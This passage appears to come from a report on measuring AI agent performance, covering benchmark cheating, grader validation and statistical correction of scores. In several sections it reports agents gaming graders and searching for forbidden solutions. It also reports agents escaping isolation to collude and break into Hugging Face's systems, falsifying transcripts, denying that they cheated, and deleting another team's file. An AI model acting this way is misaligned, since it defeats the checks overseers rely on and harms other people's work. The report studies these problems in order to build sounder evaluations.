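| Passed | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Passed with no sign of cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Share of passes that involved cheating | 37.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |
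| Runs with any attempt to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |

In the baseline condition, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. Of the 167 runs with an attempt, 161 involved a web search, and fewer than half of the 167 passed.

A run in which the agent looks up a published solution is useless as a measure of whether it can find the weakness itself, even if the lookup wasn't cheating. The baseline agents arguably weren't cheating, because they had a search tool and nobody had told them to avoid published solutions. A security tester who looked up a known attack would be doing the job well. Under the two instructions, however, the agents that searched or probed were breaking an explicit rule in the prompt. In seven cases under the severe instruction, the agent mentioned the rule in its written reasoning before breaking it.

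Kouremetis and colleagues treat the 15-point gap between passes and clean solves as score inflation, and report that some models' scores were inflated up to fivefold. This is an accurate account of how the agents got their passes, but a less convincing one of what they could do, because we can't tell whether an agent that looked up the answer could have solved the task without it.

Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks in the baseline condition, only 8 of them cleanly. Under the standard instruction it passed 20, all cleanly. GPT-5.4 went from 2 clean solves among 10 baseline passes to 9 clean solves. The researchers estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four tasks by chance, so chance is unlikely to explain these increases. Both models' baseline scores were close to what they could achieve honestly. Grok 4.20, by contrast, had 2 clean solves among 5 passes in the baseline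 condition and 1 among 4 under the severe instruction, so most of its score was probably undeserved.

The 21 models with valid runs under both conditions passed 42.4% of the tasks in the baseline condition but solved only 26.9% cleanly. With the standard instruction, they solved 36.0% cleanly. Compared with that 36.0%, the baseline pass rate overstated honest ability by about 6 points, rather than the 15 suggested by the baseline runs alone. This estimate assumes that the audit caught cheating equally well in both conditions. It also counts solutions remembered from training as honest, because remembering leaves no trace in the tool calls.

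The instructions worked much better against web searches than against other shortcuts. Runs with a forbidden search fell from 161 in the baseline condition to 25 under the severe instruction, while runs in which the agent probed its own environment for the answer rose from 15 to 20. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that the instructions redirected some agents from one method to the other. An increase of five runs is weak evidence for that, but the instructions didn't reduce the probing.

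Instructions not to cheat have had very different effects in other tests. Kouremetis and colleagues cite ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that agents can pass only by cheating. Stricter instructions cut cheating on it from over 85% to as little as 1%. But MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces figures from METR's 2025 tests in which asking agents to use only the methods the designer intended did not help. The cheating rate was 80% without the request and 95% with it. An instruction is easy to add, but a developer has to measure its effect on each model and task.

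### Why earlier audits found so little

Two earlier audits had suggested that cheating on Cybench was rare. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found it in about 0.3% of logs. The Meerkat study, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, found it in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%).

The three headline figures don't all have the same denominator. NIST's is a share of all logs, so it is most comparable to the newer study's 33.0% of runs with any attempt to cheat, or the 15.4% that both cheated and passed. Meerkat's is a share of passes, so it is comparable to the 37.1%. Dreadnode stresses in its summary of the study that counting only successful cheats understates the problem. Such a count does understate how inclined a model is to cheat, but that can't explain the difference between the 37.1% and Meerkat's figure, because both cover only passes.

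The definition of cheating probably explains more. Kouremetis and colleagues flagged a search if the query named the competition or the challenge, whether or not the agent found a solution. Earlier work counted only confirmed downloads of a solution. An agent that ran such a search, found nothing and then solved the task itself would count as a cheat in the newer study but not in the earlier work. The newer study also counted attempts to read the answer from the agent's environment.

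The test conditions also differed. The Dreadnode agents had a dedicated search tool, while NIST's agents reached the internet through their coding tools. In the baseline condition, the Dreadnode agents had no rule against using search, whereas agents in other evaluations may have had instructions that discouraged cheating. The newer study also tested more models. It didn't rerun the old logs with its own detector, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the agents and how much from the way cheating was counted. The 3.4% figure is probably too low for agents with open web access and no rule against using it, and 37.1% is probably an upper estimate of the share of passes that depended on cheating.

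### What the agents in the Hugging Face attack were looking for

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking ExploitGym, a test of cyberattack skills, broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the benchmark scored them, rather than to get the answers.

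Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

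Many of these agents could not pass honestly because their tasks were accidentally impossible. Within hours, the group had also found a way to produce the answer the grader expected for any task. They did not submit these answers because they believed that a model would read their transcripts and reject answers that were not obtained in the intended way. They hoped to learn how the grader worked from records of other runs stored at Hugging Face. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI was not checking transcripts this way, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

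An impossible task normally lowers an agent's benchmark score for a failure it could not avoid. In this case, it also meant that a persistent agent still pursuing a passing score could get one only by gaming the task. Benchmark builders therefore have a safety reason as well as a statistical one to remove broken tasks.

Grading by trajectory is also vulnerable, because an agent that expects the grader to read the record of its run has a motive to falsify that record. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's data expressed a clear interest in doing so, and about 7% of the transcripts contained altered entries. The alterations METR found were small tests, but its investigators could not rule out having missed subtler ones. In every case they saw, the agent's stated purpose was to mislead the automated grader, not a person.

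METR's account of the motive depends on what the agents wrote, and the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. The basic finding still seems solid, because the messages and reasoning support the same conclusion and many of the agents studied already had the answers.

### Do newer models cheat less?

The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark tests 20 models on 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios use 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

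| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest cheating rates. There are also signs of progress within model families. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and every Gemini 4 model cheated much less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But rates vary so widely across companies that a model's release date alone is a poor predictor of how often it cheats.

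Small differences near the top mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. A low average can also hide a consistent weakness, because a model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

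The benchmark's definition of cheating is also broader than grader gaming, covering both tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to reach the goal. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using. Comparing these rates with the 33.0% from the cybersecurity study therefore can't show a decline, because the tasks, the tools and the definition of cheating all differ. An agent that behaves well on an ordinary chore may behave differently on a task it can't complete.

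### Keeping the grader out of reach

The Berkeley researchers blame poor isolation, which lets the agent reach the software that grades it. Closing off that access has worked where developers have measured it. Exploits on *Reward Hacking Benchmark* fell by 87.7% after its developers hardened the environment, according to Kouremetis and colleagues, who regard unreleased tasks, isolated systems and no internet access as the best protection. But cutting off the internet makes a test less like real work, where looking things up is part of the job. Isolation can also fail, as it did in the Hugging Face case. And it can't protect an LLM judge from persuasion, because the judge has to see the agent's work.

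*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combines isolation with limits on the judge. The benchmark has 72 bug-fixing tasks in which the agent talks with a simulated user for up to eight turns. The system blocks the agent from files that would give away the answer and restricts outside searches where necessary. It runs the tests after every turn. A judge built on one company's model then drafts the verdict, and a reviewer built on another company's model can rewrite it before it takes effect. The two models swap roles between tasks. Test results are the main evidence, and the models decide only what the tests leave open, so a persuasive message from the agent should not turn a failed test into a pass.

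The system makes one deliberate exception. If an agent implements the right behaviour with a different interface from the reference patch, the system can propose a modified test and accept a pass on that. This would avoid rejecting a correct patch only because it uses an unexpected function name, as in the pylint example. But it also lets the agent's code influence the standard it has to meet, so a mistake by the judge and the reviewer does the most damage here.

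The conversation format adds a milder form of selection. The best agent after one turn solved 31.9% of the tasks, and the best agent after eight turns solved 81.9%. Most of the difference presumably comes from what the user reveals during the conversation. But each turn is also another attempt at the same tests, and an agent is more likely to pass tests that check little by accident in eight attempts than in one.

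### Reading the trajectories

Where isolation is incomplete, someone has to check how the agent passed. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared three ways to detect cheating on programming tasks: extra tests that the agent never sees, a check for edits to the test files, and an LLM judge. They checked the methods against human review and found that the judge was highly effective in clear cases, while the extra tests added little.

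Cheating is harder to detect in long agent runs. Kouremetis and colleagues noticed that their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, overlooked signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and the average transcript in their study had about 111. They added a program that searches for suspicious patterns, had the judge look again at cases where it and the program disagreed, and sent the remaining cases to a human reviewer. They did not measure the error rate of the whole procedure that produced the 37.1% figure. Cheating began anywhere from the first steps to the final quarter of a run, so reading only the end would not have been enough.

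Researchers have started to build material for testing such reviews. METR (2025) labelled 10,919 agent transcripts, about two thirds of them public, so that developers can measure how well their monitors detect cheating and deliberate underperformance. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) plants detectable shortcuts in command-line tasks. A program can then record with certainty that an agent took one, which avoids the errors of human and LLM reviewers. However, an agent may find other shortcuts, which the program can't detect with the same certainty.

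Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

Even reliable detection may not stop agents from cheating when they can see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected, and in a test with an AI reviewer, 34% cheated after the reviewer had rejected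 the cheat. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. Developers who run agents in teams should probably remove rejected cheats from the shared record as well as refuse them credit.

Kouremetis and colleagues want benchmarks to report the share of clean solves beside the share of passes. Four of the seven companies in their study publish cybersecurity evaluations, and none reports having audited those results for cheating. Publishing both numbers would be a clear improvement, but neither measures what the agent can do without cheating. For Claude Opus 4.8 that ability lay near the pass rate, and for Grok 4.20 it probably lay near the clean-solve rate. The most informative remedy is to rerun the affected tasks with the shortcut closed and report that result too.

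## How is a grader checked against human labels?

Developers can catch a grader's most obvious faults by running it on cases whose correct verdict they already know. To learn how often it errs on real runs, they need people to label some of those runs. A sample of about 100 usually leaves the error rates uncertain by several percentage points, and the estimates hold only for agents and tasks like those in the sample.

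### Tests that need no labels

A grader should pass a reference solution and fail both a do-nothing run and a near miss, which leaves out or alters one required step. The original τ-bench would have failed the do-nothing test. The near miss is usually the most informative case, since even a poor grader can distinguish a finished task from a do-nothing run.

*Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) ran all three tests on the graders for MiniWeb, a benchmark of 369 tasks on 65 simulated websites. MiniWeb grades every run twice. A program checks the requests the site received, and an LLM judge reads the same requests along with the screenshots and a rubric. The researchers took 183 recordings of people doing the tasks and cut each one just before its last required step to make a near miss. They also added an empty run for each recording.

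The program was right on 98.9% of these 549 cases and the judge on 98.2%. Both rejected every empty run, but each accepted 6 of 182 near misses. The program also passed all the complete recordings, but the researchers had already dropped 119 recordings that it rejected. Many of those were incomplete or out of date. Any correct recording that the program wrongly rejected would also have been dropped, so the test can't detect the program's false fails.

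### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned checks like these into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They drew on 17 widely used benchmarks, faults that other researchers had reported, and their own experience. The items on task validity cover whether the environment resets fully between tasks, whether the agent can reach the answers, and whether an automatic solver can complete each task. The items on outcome validity depend on the grader. For example, developers who use unit tests should measure how much of the code the tests cover, and those who use an LLM judge should show how accurate and consistent it is. The final part covers reporting, such as statistical significance and comparisons with simple baselines.

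One fault the checklist exposed was in SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark that kept its tests in a password-protected archive. An agent could list and overwrite the files without the password, so it could score 100% by replacing every test with one that always passes.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on websites. Its grader had accepted a pause command that never ran, a fault that a near miss would have exposed. In another CVE-Bench attack, the agent has to make the website contact a forbidden outside server. Agents passed so consistently in trial runs that the researchers suspected a bug. They found that an agent could pass by contacting the server itself. Blocking direct access to the server lowered success rates by 10%.

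The researchers report that the checklist cut CVE-Bench's overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points, and cybersecurity experts confirmed the result. The figure is probably the 32.5 points from the pause-command repair, rounded up, rather than the combined effect of both repairs.

The checklist is more useful as a list of tests to run than as a score, because a single unmet item can matter more than all the others together. Zhu, Jin and colleagues, who wrote *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, rate ten benchmarks on their website by the share of items each one satisfies. τ-bench comes fourth with 65.4 out of 100, even though an agent can pass more than a third of its airline tasks by doing nothing.

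### Automated audits of the tasks

Experts need a long time to check every task for such faults. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use language models instead. Their tool, BenchGuard, prompts a model to find contradictions among a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and software setup. In one data-analysis task, the instructions required a list of drugs in SMILES, a chemical notation, but the grading script searched for ordinary drug names, so a correct answer would have failed.

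That task comes from ScienceAgentBench, where BenchGuard found 12 faults that the benchmark's authors confirmed. That count doesn't show how many faults it missed. BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, allows a better test, because experts had independently revised 17 of 50 tasks to fix 24 problems. Five models together found 20 of the 24 (83.3%), and the best single model found 13 (54.2%). The whole audit cost less than $15.

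Of the models' 383 findings, 272 matched none of the experts' revisions. Tu and colleagues read all 272 and considered 24 to be strong candidates for real faults, covering five distinct cases. Most of the others were minor or debatable, but the reading took less than an hour. All five models also caught a fault that the experts had missed, where the reference solution dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned.

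An audit like this takes little enough effort to run before every release. But it can't replace human labels, because it examines the tasks and not the agents' runs. A grading script that looks correct in the audit may still reject a valid solution that nobody anticipated.

### Collecting the labels

Labelling starts with written criteria, which should be the same for people and the judge. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to propose follow-ups to their own papers and had agents write them up. A language model drafted the instructions and rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits to them. One draft criterion required the agent to base its method on the literature about a narrow kind of machine-learning model. A scientist widened this to include physics, chemistry and applied mathematics. Under the original wording, a sound paper could have failed for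 drawing on those fields instead.

Labellers should record their labels before seeing the grader's verdict, because a persuasive explanation can change their minds, as happened in the test of the Universal Verifier. Some of those changes were probably corrections, so it makes sense to let labellers revise their labels afterwards and to report both versions.

A second person should label at least part of the sample independently. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, one expert labelled 320 responses. Another expert labelled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's. Researchers should measure agreement before the labellers discuss their differences or a third person settles them, since discussion hides how hard the question was.

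Finally, researchers have to choose which runs to label. A random sample contains mostly easy runs that any grader would judge correctly. Runs on which two graders disagree are more informative, because at least one grader must be wrong. Researchers can label more of these runs, provided they correct for the oversampling afterwards.

### A worked example with 120 runs

Pham-Dinh and colleagues followed most of these steps. Ten agents had produced 3,759 runs on an earlier version of MiniWeb's tasks. The researchers grouped the runs by the two graders' verdicts and drew 120, half of them from the 268 runs on which the program and the judge disagreed. A labeller then decided whether each required step had succeeded, using the screenshots and logs but not the graders' verdicts.

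| Graders' verdicts | All runs | Labelled | Human: pass | Human: fail | Runs that each label represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 1,235 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 41 |
| Both fail | 2,256 | 30 | 3 | 27 | 75 |
| Only the judge passes | 187 | 36 | 34 | 2 | 5 |
| Only the program passes | 81 | 24 | 19 | 5 | 3 |

The published table is inconsistent in the last group. It lists 19 correct verdicts for the program and 7 for the judge, a total of 26, but there are only 24 runs and exactly one grader can be right about each. The counts above use the 19. Using the 7 instead would change the results below by at most about half a percentage point.

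The judge agreed with the labeller on 96 of the 120 runs, or 80%. This underestimates their agreement across all runs, because runs on which the two graders disagreed make up half of the sample but only 7% of the full set. Weighting each label by the number of runs it represents corrects for this. For example, the labeller passed three of the runs that both graders failed, and each represents 75.2 runs, so together they count as about 226.

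| Estimate for all 3,759 runs | LLM judge | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Runs passed | 1,422 | 1,316 |
| False passes | 10 | 17 |
| False fails | 290 | 402 |
| Precision | 99.3% | 98.7% |
| Recall | 83% | 76% |
| Agreement with the labeller | 92% | 89% |

Both graders seldom pass unfinished work but reject a fair amount of finished work. The judge seems better, mainly because the labeller agreed with it in 34 of the 36 cases that only it passed.

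The numbers of false fails are much less certain, because 226 of the judge's 290 are extrapolated from three labels. In the large group of runs that both graders failed, the graders were wrong on 3 of the 30 labeled runs, so the true share of errors could be from 2% to 27%, or about 50 to 600 runs. The researchers chose a good sample for comparing the two graders, since only the disagreements matter for that. To estimate how often the graders err, they would have needed more labels from the group that both failed. With 90 labels there and the same share of errors, the range would narrow to about 5% to 18%.

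A second person also labelled all 120 runs. On the 111 runs where neither person was unsure, they agreed 93.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.86. The judge's kappa with the first labeller was 0.84 and the program's was 0.77. Leaving out the nine unsure runs probably makes the two labellers look a little more consistent than they were. The labelling also exposed eight tasks with a wrong check or an unnecessary step. One check on joining a meeting passed agents that had not entered the passcode.

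### How many labels are enough

The labeller confirmed all 30 of the runs that both graders had passed, but this doesn't show that such passes are always right. If 10% of them were wrong, there would still be a 4% chance of drawing 30 correct ones (0.9 multiplied by itself 30 times). The usual upper limit on the error rate is the rate at which a perfect result would have a 5% chance. For 30 labels, that is 9.5%, the solution to (1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05. Dividing 3 by the number of labels gives nearly the same answer, 10%.

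| Labels, all confirming the grader | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

In the MiniWeb audit, an error rate of 9.5% among the 1,235 runs would add 117 false passes and lower the judge's precision from 99.3% to about 91%.

Checking a grader on rare violations takes far more labels. If 1% of runs contain a violation, a random sample of 1,000 will include about ten. A grader that catches all ten could still be missing up to 26% of violations. Labelling more of the flagged runs doesn't help, because the missed violations are among the runs the grader did not flag. Developers can look for them with a second grader, or plant violations themselves.

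### Are planted faults as hard to find as real ones?

*Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same judge on planted faults and on faults that agents had made. In its benchmark, MBABench-2.0, agents build financial spreadsheets from scratch. The judge applies 109 criteria, such as whether a single labelled date controls all the time periods. For each criterion, the researchers prepared one spreadsheet that clearly met it and one that deliberately violated it. The judge graded all 218 spreadsheets three times, giving 654 verdicts.

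Experts then graded 12 spreadsheets by four agents. The percentages that Poeltl and colleagues published for these imply the counts in the right-hand column.

| | Planted faults | Agents' own spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 654 | 1,152 |
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| Violations missed | 3.4% (11 of 327) | 11.1% (24 of 216) |
| Satisfied criteria wrongly flagged | 0.3% (1 of 327) | 1.8% (17 of 936) |

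The judge missed real violations about three times as often as planted ones, probably because the planted violations were designed to be unambiguous, whereas an agent may only partly meet a criterion. The difference barely affects overall accuracy, because agents met most of the criteria and the judge was nearly always right about those.

Planted faults are useful for finding a criterion that the judge can't apply, but the error rate they give is a best case. The rate for real spreadsheets is also less certain than 1,152 verdicts would suggest, because the verdicts come from only 12 spreadsheets and a judge that misreads one layout may make several related errors.

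Small error rates add up when a run has to meet many criteria. If the judge wrongly flags 1.8% of satisfied criteria and its errors are independent, a flawless spreadsheet has about a 14% chance of passing all 109 criteria. The benchmark therefore allows a few violations at each level of importance. This raises a flawless spreadsheet's chance of passing to 94.6%, but it also lets some flawed spreadsheets pass.

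### What the rubric leaves out

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still miss what experts care about if the rubric omits it. To test for this, Lee and colleagues gave each original paper's author three follow-ups written by agents, in random order and without names. The authors answered three questions about each follow-up. The researchers split the answers into separate criticisms, then checked whether the rubric covered each criticism and whether the judge had reached the same verdict. The published percentages imply the following counts.

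| Question for the expert | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Covered, and the judge agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve the research goal? | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| What major weaknesses would you raise as a reviewer? | 133 | 125 | 104 |
| Is it close to your own paper in quality and impact? | 73 | 55 | 35 |

On quality and impact, the rubric and judge together captured fewer than half of the experts' criticisms. The rubric left out 18 of them, and the judge disagreed with the expert on another 20. A better judge could therefore recover only about half of the missed criticisms.

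The two problems are sometimes hard to tell apart. One expert complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work motivated the new method. The rubric had two items on this, and the judge gave credit for both because the paper did compare itself with earlier work. More precise items might have helped, but some criticisms, such as that a paper doesn't tell a story, are hard to turn into rubric items.

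The perfect agreement on the research goal deserves some caution because the scientists had set those goals and edited the rubrics themselves. None of the 135 papers in the study met all the conditions, so there were probably few successes to disagree about. The comparison also starts from the experts' criticisms, so it can't show how often the judge objected to something an expert would have accepted.

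### Why agreement and kappa depend on the base rate

*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) reports that a judge agreed with the researchers about whether a description was faithful in 102 of 105 responses. The judge had called every response faithful, including the three that were not. Kappa is zero here because a judge that always gives the same answer would agree on 102 responses by chance. The researchers noticed the problem because they examined the disagreements as well as the total agreement.

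The same problem affects tests of consistency. Lee and colleagues had two judges, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, grade 52 papers four times each. GPT-6 Astra always gave the same verdict on whether a paper was both honest and complete, but only because it never passed any. On the overall grade, it gave the same answer all four times for 86.5% of the papers, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5.

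Kappa can reveal that a judge always gives the same answer, but it is hard to compare between datasets. Suppose a judge catches 90% of violations and correctly clears 90% of acceptable runs. It agrees with people on 90% of runs no matter how common violations are, but its kappa varies greatly with that rate.

| True share of violations | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.80 |
| 20% | 90% | 0.72 |
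| 5% | 90% | 0.43 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.14 |

The same judge can therefore have a kappa of 0.43 on rare violations and 0.80 on a balanced set. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by publishing the four counts used to calculate kappa.

Correlation has a different weakness, because a judge that scores every answer one point too high correlates perfectly with people but never agrees with them. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judges reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of them matched the level of agreement among people.

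### How far people agree with one another

A judge's kappa also needs to be compared with how well humans agree with each other. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, the judge's kappa with an expert was only 0.52 on what happened to a disputed claim, but the two experts reached only 0.54 with each other, so the distinction itself seems hard to make. In the study of AI-written patches for SWE-bench, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that their own projects had already merged.

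*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared its judge with five experts. On whether a model had recalled a law from memory, kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88, and the judge's kappa was 0.77. On validity, the experts' kappas ranged from 0.82 to 0.91, and the judge's was 0.82, equal to the lowest expert pair.

This comparison slightly favours the judge, because the judge is scored against the combined labels of all five experts, which contain fewer errors than one person's labels. If each person labels 95% of runs correctly and their errors are independent, two people would agree on 90.5% of runs, while a perfect judge would agree with either of them on 95% and with a majority of five on nearly all. Comparing the judge with one expert at a time is fairer. In this study that gave kappas of 0.66 to 0.88, so the conclusion that the judge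 is about as consistent as a person still holds.

Even then, a judge's errors may do more harm than a person's. Different people tend to make different mistakes, and many of these cancel out in an average. A judge may make the same mistake on every run by a particular agent, which can change the ranking.

### Can a judge take a person's place?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this comparison into a yes-or-no test. It needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla label the same runs. The test leaves out Ana and checks, for each run, whether her label or the judge's better matches Ben's and Carla's labels. A tie counts for both Ana and the judge.

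The judge beats Ana if its share of wins and ties is significantly higher than hers, after her share is reduced to allow for the higher cost of human labels. The test then leaves out Ben and Carla in turn, correcting for multiple comparisons. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people. Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them.

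Large projects can seldom have the same people label every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for this. The test draws several human labels for each item, typically three, replaces one at random with the judge's label, and measures how agreement among the labels changes. It repeats this many times on resampled items. By default, the judge passes if disagreement rises by less than 10% in at least 95% of the repetitions. For example, if the chance-corrected agreement among the human labels is 0.60, it has to stay above 0.56 when the judge's label replaces one of them.

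Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35.3%) with the default prompt. This rose to 95 (47.3%) when each model used its best prompt, though trying five prompts gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Judges that passed with 300 items often needed only about 100 to pass.

These tests are clearly better than an arbitrary threshold for kappa. But they compare the judge with a typical labeller, so they can't detect a mistake that the judge shares with the labellers. If an agent's confident closing report misleads the labellers, a judge that makes the same mistake will pass.

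### Runs with more than one defensible verdict

All of these measures assume that each run has one correct label, which is not always true. In Ivan Rossi's flight change, the airline's policy is ambiguous, so a careful reviewer could accept either a change or a refusal.

Suppose 100 runs depend on that clause and every reviewer considers both verdicts reasonable. If 80% of the reviewers choose "pass" when they have to pick one, a judge that always chooses "fail" will agree with them only 20% of the time, even though they would not call any of its verdicts wrong. The low agreement reflects how the reviewers and the judge choose between two reasonable verdicts rather than how well the judge evaluates the runs.

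Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, show that developers can choose the wrong judge when labellers must give one answer even though several are reasonable. They had five commercial models rate the toxicity of online comments. The judge that did best by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one chosen after accounting for ambiguity. Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting labellers mark every answer they consider reasonable, or adding "maybe" as an option.

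When a verdict on an agent is ambiguous, the task often needs fixing, and clarifying the policy is then better than accepting two answers. Some questions, such as whether a message to a customer was rude, will stay ambiguous however clear the rules are.

### When the agents or the judge change

The same grader can have a different error rate depending on which runs it grades. Suppose a grader catches every obvious failure but only half of the subtle ones. A weak agent fails 600 of 1,000 runs, 60 of them subtly, so the grader passes 30 of the 600 failures, or 5%. A stronger agent fails only 100 of 1,000 runs, but 60 of them are still subtle failures, so the grader passes 30 of the 100, or 30%.

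Agreement between graders can differ from agent to agent even within one study. On the same tasks, MiniWeb's two graders agreed on 90.5% of one agent's runs and 95.9% of another's. The human labels cover only agents that had not trained on the benchmark's data, so they can't show whether the graders are equally accurate on the trained agent.

In *Into the Unknown*, the experts reviewed papers by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but none by GPT-6 Astra, which was both the highest-scoring agent and the judge. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of 15 papers, while the next-best agent passed on 6. That lead may well be real, but the validation can't rule out that the judge favoured its own model's work.

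Poeltl and colleagues checked for such favouritism by regrading 303 spreadsheets with Claude Fable 5.1, a stronger model from a different company than the original judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent built on Fable 5.1 trailed one built on GPT-6 Astra by 11.3 points under the original judge and 11.6 under the new one, and this 0.3-point change is well within chance. The ranking of the three agents tested stayed the same. However, the new judge scored the spreadsheets 1.9 points lower on average, so scores from different judges are not directly comparable.

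A developer who changes the judge can test the new judge on runs that people have already labelled. A new generation of agents needs fresh labels, because its mistakes may not appear in the old set. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* collected new labels for five newer models before using its judge on them, and reported agreement separately for each sample.

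## How can a score be corrected for the grader's mistakes?

If people label a few hundred of an agent's runs, a short calculation can remove the grader's average error from the agent's score. The corrected score is less precise than the raw score appears to be, and using the same error rates for every agent can rank the agents in the wrong order. If the grader is a model that is no better at judging the task than the agent is at doing it, using the grader can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most about half.

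### Working back from the observed score

A run can pass in two ways. Either the agent succeeded and the grader recognised it, or the agent failed and the grader missed the failure. In terms of sensitivity (the share of good runs passed) and specificity (the share of bad runs failed):

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives:

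true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for screening tests. In the earlier example based on DynamicMCPBench, the correction recovers the true rate of 10% from the weak agent's score of 15.9%, since (0.159 + 0.899 − 1) / (0.680 + 0.899 − 1) = 0.10. Multiplying the score by the grader's precision, as the study of safety judges did with attack success rates, would remove the false passes but not restore the good runs that the grader failed.

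*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same grader scores weak agents too high and strong ones too low. If it passes 30% of bad runs and fails 10% of good ones, its scores are too high for agents with a true success rate below 75% and too low for those above it. These error rates also make agents look more alike, reducing a true difference of 10 points to 6.

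### Why each agent needs its own error rates

Suppose two agents both score 60%, but the grader misses more of agent B's failures, perhaps because B writes more convincing closing reports.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Calculation | 0.55 / 0.85 | 0.40 / 0.70 |
| True rate | 64.7% | 57.1% |

A developer who used the average specificity of 0.875 for both agents would get 61.3% for each and report a tie. Using the average can also reverse the ranking. If A had scored 58%, its true rate would be 62.4%, still well above B's, but the shared correction would give A 58.7% and B 61.3%.

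*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal like this in real data. LLM judges graded how two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered academic questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3.

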